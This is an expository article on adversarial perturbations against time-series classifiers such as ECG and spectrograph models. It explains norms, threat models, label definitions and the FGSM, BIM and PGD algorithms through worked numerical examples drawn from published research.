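# Adversarial perturbations for time-series classifiers and the constraints that keep them imperceptible

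## Time series, classifiers and adversarial examples

A time-series classifier is a program that assigns a class to an ordered sequence of measurements. For example, it might label a heartbeat trace "normal rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation", or a household's electricity readings "kettle" or "toaster". An adversarial example is a sequence that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that the classifier assigns the wrong class, although the sequence still looks the same and its true class has not changed. In a much-used example from *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) took a spectrograph of Robusta coffee beans, a curve that records a sample's response to light at each wavelength. A deep neural network classified the curve correctly, but classified it as Arabica after they added a small perturbation.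 Arabica beans are worth more, so a seller who could tamper with the reading could pass Robusta off as Arabica in a food-control test.

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to a picture that would most increase a network's error, and found that a "hardly perceptible" change was enough to make the network misclassify it. The same change also fooled a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of such networks and gave a fast way to compute the perturbation. Outside speech recognition, work on time series began with Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Crafting for Time Series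 Classification with Elastic Similarity Measures*. They attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the class of the closest stored series, on a single simulated dataset. Attacks on deep networks followed in 2019. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked one on 85 datasets and lowered its accuracy on all but one; Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, covered both deep and nearest-neighbour classifiers on 42 datasets; and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, turned to electrocardiograms (ECGs), the electrical traces of the heart. The field is still small, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) calls it an emerging area compared with image recognition.

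### The series and where they come from

A univariate time series is an ordered list of T real numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), one for each time step. A multivariate series consists of several such lists recorded together, such as the leads of a hospital ECG, and can be written as a table with one row per channel. The perturbation r has the same shape as x, and the attacked series is x + r. The index does not have to be time. Researchers also treat the coffee curves as time series, although their 286 points lie along a wavelength axis.

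Most of the experiments use the UCR archive, a public collection from the University of California, Riverside. Its curators, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, report in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) that it began with sixteen datasets in 2002, grew from 45 to 85 in 2015 and reached 128 in 2018. An attack paper that mentions 85 datasets therefore uses the 2015 edition. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so other laboratories can reproduce results exactly. The UEA archive is a sister collection of 30 multivariate datasets; *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) describes it and the larger collections that followed.

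Many of the datasets are tiny. Coffee has 28 training series and 28 test series, so misclassifying one more test series lowers accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points. The choice of datasets matters even more, as Dau and colleagues showed with a spoof. They deleted the first quarter of every series, measured Euclidean distance on the rest, and reported results on twenty datasets, where the method beat the standard distance every time. On all 85 datasets, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Results on a handful of datasets warrant the same caution, and small selections are still common. For example, *GENADA* (2026), a framework for generating attacks, uses three univariate datasets.

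The phrase "true class" raises a further difficulty. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets back to their origins and found that in 52 of them the class answers no real prediction problem. In 41 the test series are not independent of the training series, and for 65 more, including Coffee, the records are too thin to tell. ECGFiveDays contains heartbeats from a single person, and the class is the date of the recording. In another dataset, the class is which of 52 pigs produced an airway-pressure trace. The true class in such data is a fact about the file's history, whereas for coffee or cardiac rhythm it is at least a fact about the beans or the heart. An attack on such data can change the predicted class, but it is hard to see how anyone could look at an altered heartbeat and confirm that it still belongs to the earlier date.

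Before 2018 the curators distributed every series in z-normalised form. They subtracted the series' mean from each value and divided the result by the series' standard deviation, giving a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dau and colleagues defend this with GunPoint, a dataset in which a camera tracks an actor's hand as the actor either draws a gun or points a finger. If the camera is zoomed in or an actor wears higher heels in a later recording, z-normalisation removes the resulting change in the hand's recorded height, which has nothing to do with the gesture.

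Z-normalisation also gives perturbations a common unit. On a z-normalised series, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of that series' own standard deviation, whether the original values were millivolts or kilowatts, so experimenters can run one attack with one budget across dozens of unrelated datasets. Where they could, the curators left the datasets added in 2018 unnormalised, and on those 0.1 has no fixed meaning until the experimenter rescales them. A system that normalises its input will also undo part of the perturbation, and it will completely remove a constant added to every value. Chen and colleagues therefore kept their altered ECGs at mean 0 and variance 1.

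### From a series to a predicted class

A classifier learns from pairs, each made of a series and its class. The network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked is a residual network, or ResNet, a design borrowed from image recognition. Nine layers slide short filters along the series and pick up local patterns, a tenth averages the results over time, and a final layer computes one number for each class. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

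pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. In an invented example, a Robusta curve produces logits of 2.0 for Robusta and 1.0 for Arabica, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If a perturbation moves the logits to 1.4 and 1.6, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55, and the predicted class changes to Arabica. To change the prediction, the attacker only has to make Arabica's logit larger than Robusta's.

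To do that efficiently the attacker uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one series. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the coffee example it is 0.31 before the attack and 0.80 after it. In training, a program adjusts the network's internal weights so that the loss falls. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input so that the loss rises. The tool in both cases is a gradient, and for the attack it is the gradient with respect to the input: a list of T numbers g₁, g₂, …, where gₜ gives the rate at which the loss changes when the value at time step t increases. Backpropagation, the routine that trains the network, computes the whole list cheaply. For a small perturbation,

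loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + Σₜ gₜrₜ

and an attacker who gives each rₜ the same sign as gₜ makes every term in the sum positive.

A small perturbation can be enough because its effects add up across the series. If the gradient has size 0.02 at each of the 286 points of a coffee curve, moving every point by 0.1 in the harmful direction raises the loss by 286 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.57. That takes the loss from 0.31 to 0.88, past the 0.69 at which a two-class prediction flips. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out and would typically shift the loss by only about 0.03, so a classifier that copes well with noisy sensors may have no protection against an adversary. Real networks don't follow a straight-line approximation exactly, but the arithmetic captures the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

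Computing the loss requires the correct class, which an attacker may not know. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the network's prediction instead, which is a good substitute when the network is usually right.

Some classifiers, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier, have no gradient for an attack to use. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no logits and instead compares distances, often by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches the time axes of two series to align them before comparing their values. Oregi and colleagues obtained a gradient by softening the classifier and differentiating the DTW distance along the best alignment. Karim and colleagues trained a neural network, the "student", to imitate the classifier's predictions and used the student's gradients.

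### What the attacker knows and wants

These attacks require someone who can alter the data. Chen and colleagues describe a cardiologist with a financial motive to fool an insurer's checks, and a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way to an online diagnosis service. If either swapped in another patient's ECG, a system that compares new recordings with the patient's earlier ones would catch it, because ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints. A small perturbation preserves the patient's own pattern, so the attacker has a practical reason to keep the change small even if nobody looks at the recording.

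NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main division by knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for detecting attacks on time-series classifiers, defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one who has only its observable outputs. These are the usual definitions, but researchers use "black-box" more loosely. In their black-box experiments, Karim and colleagues used only the predicted class, without probabilities or the training data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use the term for transfer, in which the attacker computes a perturbation against one network and tries it on another. Their second network had a different architecture but was trained on the same series, which gives the attacker a considerable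 advantage. Because "black-box" covers attackers with quite different resources, a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker had access to. White-box success rates are easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues chose white-box access to explore the upper bound of what an adversary could do.

A targeted attack aims for a class chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in the Coffee dataset. Chen and colleagues' ECG data has four classes (normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise), which give twelve ordered pairs of starting class and target class, and some pairs may be easier to attack than others. The attacker's motive usually determines which kind of attack matters. For example, someone who wants to bill for a treatment needs a particular diagnosis, and so a targeted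 attack.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked series whose predicted class changes, or, for a targeted attack, changes to the chosen class. The denominator varies between studies. Chen and colleagues attacked only recordings that the model already classified correctly, which were 6,081 of the 8,528 in their dataset. Others report the fall in accuracy over the whole test set, which is a different quantity. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 series before an attack and on 20 afterwards, its accuracy has fallen by 60 percentage points, but the attack has changed at least 60 of the 80 correct predictions, a success rate of at least 75%.

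### A bent line and a shade of grey

Neither number involves any check on the true class. In the formal definition that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give, an adversarial example must change the predicted class while keeping the distance between the original and the altered series below a limit. The definition treats a small distance as a sign that the true class is unchanged. This assumption is easy to accept for photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the familiar example of a panda, where the two pictures look identical and anyone can see that the animal is still a panda.

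The shortcut is less reliable for time series, partly because of how people look at them. Chen and colleagues take an array of values between −1 and 1, add a few perturbations of amplitude 0.1 to make a second array, and draw both arrays as strips of grey and as plotted lines. The differences stand out much more in the lines. A change of 0.1 is 5% of the range. In an ordinary grey-scale image, that is about 13 shades out of 256, in a patch whose neighbours vary anyway. On a plot ten centimetres tall, it moves a point by half a centimetre and puts a kink in the line, which is easy to notice because people judge a curve by its shape. The figure shows only one pair of arrays, and the size of the effect must depend on how they are drawn. A 30-second ECG in this dataset has 9,000 points, and on a screen 2,000 pixels wide a fine ripple might only make the line look slightly thicker.

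Viewers are also less reliable judges of time series than of photographs. Karim and colleagues observe that almost anyone can sort photographs into rough classes, whereas telling one class of time series from another may take expertise. A layperson can notice that a heartbeat trace has acquired odd little peaks, but it takes a cardiologist to judge whether it still shows atrial fibrillation. Checking the class of an altered coffee spectrograph would probably require a chemist to test a fresh sample of the beans.

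A classifier does not necessarily depend on the shape that people see. Swelam and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rearranged the time steps of every series in the same scrambled order, which made the curves meaningless to a human. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of the 112 datasets tested, so a classifier can perform those tasks using only the values at fixed positions.

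The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how visible it is. Adding 0.1 to every value of a series moves the whole curve up slightly but keeps its shape, while alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 from one value to the next makes it jagged. Both perturbations have the same largest absolute change, total absolute change and Euclidean length. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) criticizes such measures for failing to capture the true similarity between time series.

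## The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example must change the prediction while staying within a bounded distance of the original. These conditions conflict, since a larger perturbation can usually push the prediction further. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tests 102 implementations of image attacks and treats them all as attempts at one problem with two objectives, a wrong prediction and a small r. No single perturbation is best on both, so every attack has to trade one against the other, which requires a way to measure the size of r.

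### Four norms and a four-point series

A norm turns a perturbation into such a number. Four are in common use:

L0 = the number of points where rₜ is not zero

L1 = Σₜ |rₜ|

L2 = √(Σₜ rₜ²)

L∞ = the largest |rₜ|

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used L0, L2 and L∞ for images as rough approximations of human perception, and conceded that no distance measure captures it perfectly. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change its L0 value, but researchers treat it as one.

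A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how much depends on the choice. Take a series of four values and the score

x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

The classifier assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The series x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.40, so it is in class A, and the attacker must lower the score by 0.40 to reach the boundary.

L∞ measures only the largest change at any point, so the attacker moves every point by the same amount ε, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by ε(1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4ε, so ε = 0.10 is enough. L1 measures the total change. A unit of change lowers the score by 2 at the second point and by at most 1 anywhere else, so the attacker changes only the second point, raising it by 0.20. Under L2 the smallest sufficient change is proportional to the weights. *DeepFool* (2015), an image attack built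 on this linear case, describes it geometrically as the projection of x onto the boundary. Here the change is −0.40/5.5 times the weights, where 5.5 is the sum of the squared weights, and its length is 0.171. L0 counts only how many points change, and one is enough. The attacker could even use the third point, but would have to lower it by 0.80.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
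| (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10, −0.10) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| (−0.073, 0.145, −0.036, −0.036) | 4 | 0.29 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
| (0, 0.20, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, −0.80, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All four perturbations have the same effect on the score. For any linear classifier, the size of the smallest change is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights (4 here) for L∞, by the Euclidean length of the weights (2.345) for L2, and by the largest absolute weight (2) for L1.

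Under a fixed L∞ bound, the sum of absolute perturbations can grow with the length of the series, so an attacker can make a larger total change to a longer series. This fits an observation by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues that networks trained on short series were harder to fool, which they attribute to the smaller total perturbation available to the attacker. ItalyPowerDemand, the dataset with the shortest series at 24 points, was the second hardest to attack.

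Budgets in different norms are hard to compare because the L2 size of a perturbation depends on the length of the series. A perturbation of 0.1 at every point of a series with T points has an L2 norm of 0.1√T, which is 0.49 for 24 points, 1.69 for a coffee curve and 9.49 for a 9,000-point ECG. A z-normalised series has an L2 norm of √T, so in each case the perturbation's norm is a tenth of the series' norm. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) preferred L2 to L∞ because they wanted to measure the overall quantity of noise and not only its peak. That is reasonable, but an L2 figure is hard to interpret without the length of the series.

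### Three ways to combine the conditions

The minimum-distance form makes the changed class a requirement and the distance the thing to minimise:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

For a targeted attack, the requirement becomes class(x + r) = t, where t is the chosen class. The optimisation gives a separate distance for each series, which is 0.10 for the four-point series under L∞. This perturbation puts the series exactly on the boundary, where the score of 0 does not indicate either class, so the attacker has to go slightly further. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, notes that DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by a small constant for this reason. In the example, a factor of 1.02 changes the score to −0.008.

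Searching for the smallest change that alters the prediction has a solution as long as the classifier ever predicts another class, but that change may be too large to be useful. The search may also miss the smallest change, because a neural network's decision boundary is curved and a gradient-based algorithm usually finds a nearby crossing that may not be the nearest. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) checks for two properties of a true L2 minimum. The perturbation should stop working as soon as it is scaled down, and it should meet the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations failed the right-angle test. The distance found by such an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and the classifier may be more fragile than that distance suggests.

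The fixed-budget form swaps the roles. The attacker chooses a budget ε and does as much damage as possible inside the epsilon-ball:

maximise loss(x + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The clipping algorithms in the next section solve this problem. In the example, the attack raises the loss by lowering the score to 0.40 − 4ε, where ε is the budget. A budget of 0.05 lowers the score to 0.20 and leaves the class unchanged, while a budget of 0.15 lowers it to −0.20 and changes the class. The attack returns a perturbed series in both cases, so the experimenter has to run the classifier on that series to see whether the attack worked.

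A fixed-budget attack also uses its whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough. With ε = 0.15, every point moves by 0.15, although just over 0.10 would have worked. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that such attacks typically end on the edge of the allowed set. The larger change makes the wrong prediction more confident, but that may be of no use to an attacker who wants the perturbation to be hard to see. *GENADA* uses the full budget by design. During training, its generator produces changes of up to ε at each point, but in the actual attack the program keeps only the sign of each change and moves every point by exactly ε.

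A fixed-budget attack can fail because the ball contains no series that the classifier assigns to another class, as with ε = 0.05 above, or because the search missed one. The failure alone does not show which. For a linear classifier, a direct calculation answers the question. For neural networks the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They count 18 proposed defences that stronger attacks later showed to be weaker than first reported. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, describe gradient attacks as "sound but incomplete", meaning that a successful attack gives a real counterexample but a failed one does not prove that none exists.

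The two forms also lead to different statistics. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at budget ε as the share of series whose adversarial example lies within distance ε. Suppose a minimum-distance attack on five series finds L∞ distances of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.90. The success rate is then 40% at a budget of 0.05 and 60% at 0.1, and the median distance, 0.08, is the smallest budget at which at least half of the attacks succeed. A fixed-budget attack at 0.1 would give only the 60% success rate and would not distinguish the series that needs 0.30 from the one that needs 0.90. This is why *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) argues that minimum-distance attacks give a more complete picture of a model's robustness.

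The weighted form drops both hard requirements and adds the two objectives together:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · penalty(x + r)

The penalty is positive while the classifier still predicts the old class and falls to zero once the prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner used this form because the requirement of a changed class is too irregular for standard optimisation methods to handle directly. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. In the example, suppose the penalty is the score itself, or zero if the score is negative. The best perturbation is then −c/2 times the weights, and it leaves a score of 0.40 − 2.75c until that reaches zero. With c = 0.05 the attack stops at a score of 0.26, and with c = 0.10 at 0.125. Both attacks fail even though the solver finds the optimum, because reducing the score to zero would increase the distance term by more than it reduced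 the weighted penalty. From c = 0.146 upwards, the best perturbation is the one with the minimum L2 norm, 0.171.

In theory any larger c gives that same answer, but in practice a gradient method with a large c moves quickly towards the new class in its first steps and does little to keep the distance small. When Carlini and Wagner varied c on images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. The right value also differs between series. If the four-point series had scored 0.80, it would have needed c = 0.29. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for c separately for each image, which takes many runs. Pialla and colleagues set the weights in their own attacks to 1 throughout, which takes much less computation. But when such an attack fails, the cause may be the choice of weight rather than an unusually robust classifier.

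The weighted form also does not limit the size of the perturbation. With a large c, the attack can change the prediction through a perturbation that anyone would notice, so the experimenter has to measure its size afterwards.

The optimisation problem stated near the start of a paper doesn't always match the one its attack solves. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define generating an adversarial series as a minimum-distance problem, but both of their attacks use a fixed budget of 0.1. Chen and colleagues also start with the minimum-distance form, but then solve the weighted form with a smoothness measure in place of the norm.

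### Why the perturbed series must stay close

Without a limit on distance, the task is trivial. The attacker can replace x with any series that the classifier already puts in class B, such as (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), which scores −0.90. Formally, this is a perturbation, r = (−0.3, 0.4, −0.2, −0.2), and it changes the predicted class. But if the new series really belongs to class B, the classifier has made no mistake. Chen and colleagues did the same thing when they substituted another patient's ECG.

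The limit is a proxy for two requirements. The true class must stay the same, so that the new prediction is wrong, and nobody should notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues separate these requirements in their classification of attackers. Some attackers need an "indistinguishable" perturbation, whose result a person could not tell from the original, while others need only a "content-preserving" one, which may be obvious as long as the content survives.

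In their example of content that survives an obvious change, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture or adds a wide border to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers see the change at once but don't care, since it is still the same match. Similarly, a cardiologist would immediately see a strong mains hum in an ECG but might still read atrial fibrillation underneath it.

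An imperceptible change can also alter the true class when that class depends on a fine distinction. Suppose a household's electricity series belongs to the class "over the limit" if any reading exceeds 3 kilowatts. Raising the highest reading from 2.99 to 3.01 is invisible on any ordinary plot, but it changes the true class, so a classifier that now predicts "over the limit" is right. The swapped ECG is an even clearer case because it is a genuine recording.

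Which requirement matters depends on the attacker, and for some attackers neither matters much. If no person or program checks the coffee spectrograph before the classifier reads it, a seller who can alter the file can paste in a curve from real Arabica beans without using gradients. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about road signs, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In 2018 they looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling case, though they accepted that many attackers would benefit from being harder to spot. The insurance fraud that Chen and colleagues describe comes closer than most to such a case, because the altered trace has to pass as the patient's own.

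A norm is an imperfect stand-in for either requirement. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) argue that an ε-ball around a time series can contain series from other classes. They call an adversarial example "valid" only if it still belongs to the original's true class. They report perturbed series that were further from their originals, in L2 and L∞, than series of two different classes were from each other. This is a good reason to distrust a fixed ε, but it doesn't show that the true class changed, since a series can move a long way without moving towards another class.

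Norms can also overstate a change that nobody would see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible yet large in every norm. Similarly, if a spike in a heartbeat trace climbs steadily from 0 to 5 over ten samples, delaying the trace by one sample changes each value on the slope by 0.5. That is five times the usual L∞ budget, but the plot looks the same. Later sections cover experiments on what people notice and on whether a perturbed series keeps its true class.

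### Series without a fixed range

An attack on images must also keep every value of x + r between the darkest and brightest possible pixel values, usually scaled to 0 and 1. Optimisation textbooks call this a box constraint. Carlini and Wagner compare three ways of enforcing it, one of which rewrites each pixel as a function whose output always stays within the range.

Most time series have no fixed range of valid values, so the adaptations drop the box constraint. Chen and colleagues note that time-series measurements have no box constraints, and Pialla and colleagues removed the limits of 0 and 1 when they adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call their minimum-distance problem "box-constrained", but their formula contains no box, so the phrase is probably left over from the image literature.

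Without the box constraint, the algorithm is simpler and the attacker has more freedom. If the four-point series had to stay between 0 and 1, the last perturbation in the table would be impossible, because it takes the third value from 0.3 to −0.5. Lowering that value to 0 would reduce the score by only 0.15. With no range limit, changing any single point with a non-zero weight can change the class, so limiting the number of changed points does not constrain an attack on a linear classifier. For pictures, the box also caps the L∞ size of any change at the full range of a pixel, whereas for time series only the budget limits the perturbation.

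Physical limits still apply even if the formulas omit them. An electricity meter cannot report negative consumption, and an amplifier saturates. Z-normalisation obscures these limits because it maps them to different values for each series. If a household's readings have a mean of 0.1 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 0.5, zero consumption becomes −0.2 after normalisation. If an attack subtracts a further 0.1, the usual budget, where the meter read zero, the result corresponds to a reading of −0.05 kilowatts. A person might not notice the change, but a one-line check for negative values would detect it.

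Normalisation adds a constraint when it is part of the deployed system. Fink and colleagues studied a network that helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. The network reads windows of a two-channel series from radiation monitors, and the system z-normalises each window first. If an attacker changes a single normalised value directly, the window no longer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no signal from the monitors could have produced it. Fink and colleagues prove that every L∞ ball around a normalised window, however small, contains such impossible points.

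They then measured how much this matters on 296 test windows, using robust accuracy, the share of windows on which the attack fails. Attacking the network's input directly with a standard toolkit gave a robust accuracy of 9.5%. When they passed the same attacked windows through the real system and counted only those that fit their noise model for the monitors, the figure rose to 76.7%. An attack that accounted for the preprocessing and the noise model from the start gave 79.4%. So most of the direct attack's apparent successes were inputs that the system would never receive or that lost their effect as they passed through it.

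Normalisation explains only part of that gap, because the direct attack also altered the zeros that pad short windows and ignored how the two channels vary together. In a separate run that froze the mean and standard deviation at their original values but left everything else in place, the toolkit reported 77.7% and the checked figure was 86.8%. Attacks on UCR data usually perturb series after normalisation too, so if the assumed target classifier would normalise its input again, the published success rates may be too high for the same reason.

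### Which label counts

A "wrong" prediction has to differ from something, and researchers disagree about what. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. The attack succeeds if the prediction for x + r differs from

- the model's prediction for x,
- the true class of x, or
- the true class of x + r.

The definitions agree if the model classified x correctly and the perturbation does not change the true class. Otherwise they can disagree, as the four-point series shows. Suppose a series truly belongs to class B whenever its second value exceeds 0.35, and to class A otherwise. The original's second value is 0.2, so it belongs to A. The L1 attack raises this value to just over 0.40, and the classifier switches to B. The attack succeeds by the first two definitions but fails by the last, because the altered series now belongs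 to B and the classifier is right. The L∞ attack raises the same value only to about 0.30, so the true class is still A, and the attack succeeds by all three definitions.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the classifier's output with the true class of x + r, because only then is a mismatch guaranteed to be a real error. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that this label is usually unavailable. In some applications, the true class of the original x is the better reference anyway. The seller's beans remain Robusta however the curve is altered, so classifying them as Arabica is an error even if the altered curve could pass for a genuine Arabica one.

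The time-series papers use the first two definitions, sometimes both. Pialla and colleagues count an attack as successful if the predicted class changes, whatever the true class is. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define an adversarial series in the same way but report the fall in accuracy, which depends on the true labels. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a classifier might be right on 70 of 100 series before an attack changes 60 of its predictions, 50 that were right and 10 that were wrong, with 4 of the wrong ones becoming right by accident. The attack's success rate is 60% when measured against the original predictions, while the number of errors measured against the true labels rises from 30 to 76.

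Whether an attack is measured against the true label or the model's original prediction matters for series the model already misclassifies. Measured against the true label, these series need no perturbation. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier has 80% accuracy, an attack that accepts any wrong class needs no change in 20% of cases. Including those zeros in the mean distance understates how much the attack has to change the other series. Measured against the original prediction, an attack on a misclassified series may correct the prediction. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' attacks failed to lower accuracy on only one dataset, DiatomSizeReduction, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attack. Most of its predictions there were already wrong, and changing a wrong prediction cannot lower accuracy.

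## Clipping the perturbation to an epsilon-ball

The simplest way to keep a perturbation small is to fix a budget ε and let no value of the series move more than ε from its original value. This is the fixed-budget form of the attack with the L∞ norm. The usual algorithms are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). All three follow the sign of the gradient, but they differ in how many steps they take and where they start.

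### One signed step

An attacker who trusts the linear approximation, in which the loss rises by Σₜ gₜrₜ, has to solve

maximise Σₜ gₜrₜ subject to |rₜ| ≤ ε for every t

The limit applies to each point separately. Moving one point uses up none of another point's allowance, so the attacker can choose the best rₜ for each time step on its own. No term gₜrₜ can exceed ε|gₜ|, and it reaches that value when rₜ has size ε and the same sign as gₜ. The best perturbation is therefore

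r = ε · sign(g)

which raises the linearised loss by ε Σₜ |gₜ|. This is FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images. It needs only one gradient, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues point out that this makes it fast enough to perturb series in real time.

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a point that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the most sensitive one. In the four-point linear classifier, whose weights are 1, −2, 0.5 and 0.5, FGSM with ε = 0.10 lowers the score by 0.40. The second point accounts for 0.20 of that, and the third and fourth for 0.05 each. Moving those two doesn't increase the perturbation's L∞ norm, but a viewer sees all four points move.

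FGSM is the best single step only for the linearised loss. If the loss peaks when the value at some time step has moved by 0.06, a step of 0.10 overshoots the peak, and a step of 0.30 may leave the loss lower than it was at the start. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues saw this kind of failure on FordA, a dataset of engine-noise recordings with 500 points each. At larger values of ε, FGSM no longer fooled the network, while BIM cut its accuracy almost to zero.

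### BIM, line by line

BIM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio devised for images, replaces the single step with a series of smaller ones. Its settings are the number of steps I, the step size α and the budget ε.

1. Set x′ = x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x′.
3. Replace x′ with x′ + α · sign(g).
4. Replace x′ with min{x + ε, max{x − ε, x′}}, point by point.
5. Go back to line 2 until I steps are complete, then return x′.

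Unlike FGSM, the program recomputes the gradient at the current perturbed series on every step (line 2). Line 3 takes an FGSM step of size α, and line 4 clips the result. The inner maximum raises any value below x − ε to that limit, and the outer minimum lowers any value above x + ε to that limit. Both limits are relative to the original series x, not the result of the previous step, so no value can move more than ε from its original, however many steps the attacker takes. Pialla and colleagues write the same operation on the perturbation itself, setting rₜ to ε if it is above ε and to −ε if it is below −ε.

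This example takes three steps of 0.04 on the four-point series, with a budget of 0.10. The classifier is linear, so the gradient's signs are minus, plus, minus, minus at every step.

| Stage | Series x′ | Size of each change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30) | 0 | 0.40 |
| After step 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.26, 0.26) | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| After step 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
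| Step 3, before clipping | (0.38, 0.32, 0.18, 0.18) | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Step 3, after clipping | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The third step moves the series across the decision boundary into class B, and clipping pulls it back to exactly the boundary. Further steps change nothing, since each one pushes every point outwards by 0.04 and clipping returns it to 0.10 from its original value. With a budget of 0.11, the score would end at −0.04 and the attack would succeed.

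Every point has ended at plus or minus ε, where FGSM would have put it in one step, so BIM's extra steps gain nothing on a linear classifier. They help when the gradient changes between steps. At the time step where the loss peaks at a change of 0.06, BIM raises the change to 0.04 and then to 0.08, where the gradient has reversed, so the next step returns it to 0.04. This is near the peak and within the budget. BIM takes more computing time than FGSM. Pialla and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations, so each series required 1,000 gradients instead of one.

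### PGD and the L2 ball

PGD starts at a random point in the epsilon-ball and otherwise repeats the same loop. The random start matters when the gradient at the original series is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction, because an attack that starts from a nearby point may find a more damaging perturbation. An experimenter can also run PGD from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

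*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025) gives pseudo-code for FGSM, BIM and PGD that, after the perturbation, clips every value to the range between the smallest and largest values in the test set. This restores a version of the box constraint that others drop for time series. The step rarely changes a value, because it affects only those within ε of either end of that range.

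Projection replaces a perturbation that has left the ε-ball with the nearest one inside it. Under the L∞ norm, this means clipping the perturbation at each time step, rₜ, to the range [−ε, ε]. Clipping gives the nearest perturbation because the squared distance is a sum over time steps, so the program can minimise each term separately. If ε is 0.10, an rₜ of 0.12 becomes 0.10.

An L2 ball has no separate limit for each point. It limits the length of the whole perturbation, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor:

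r ← r · ε / ‖r‖₂ whenever ‖r‖₂ > ε

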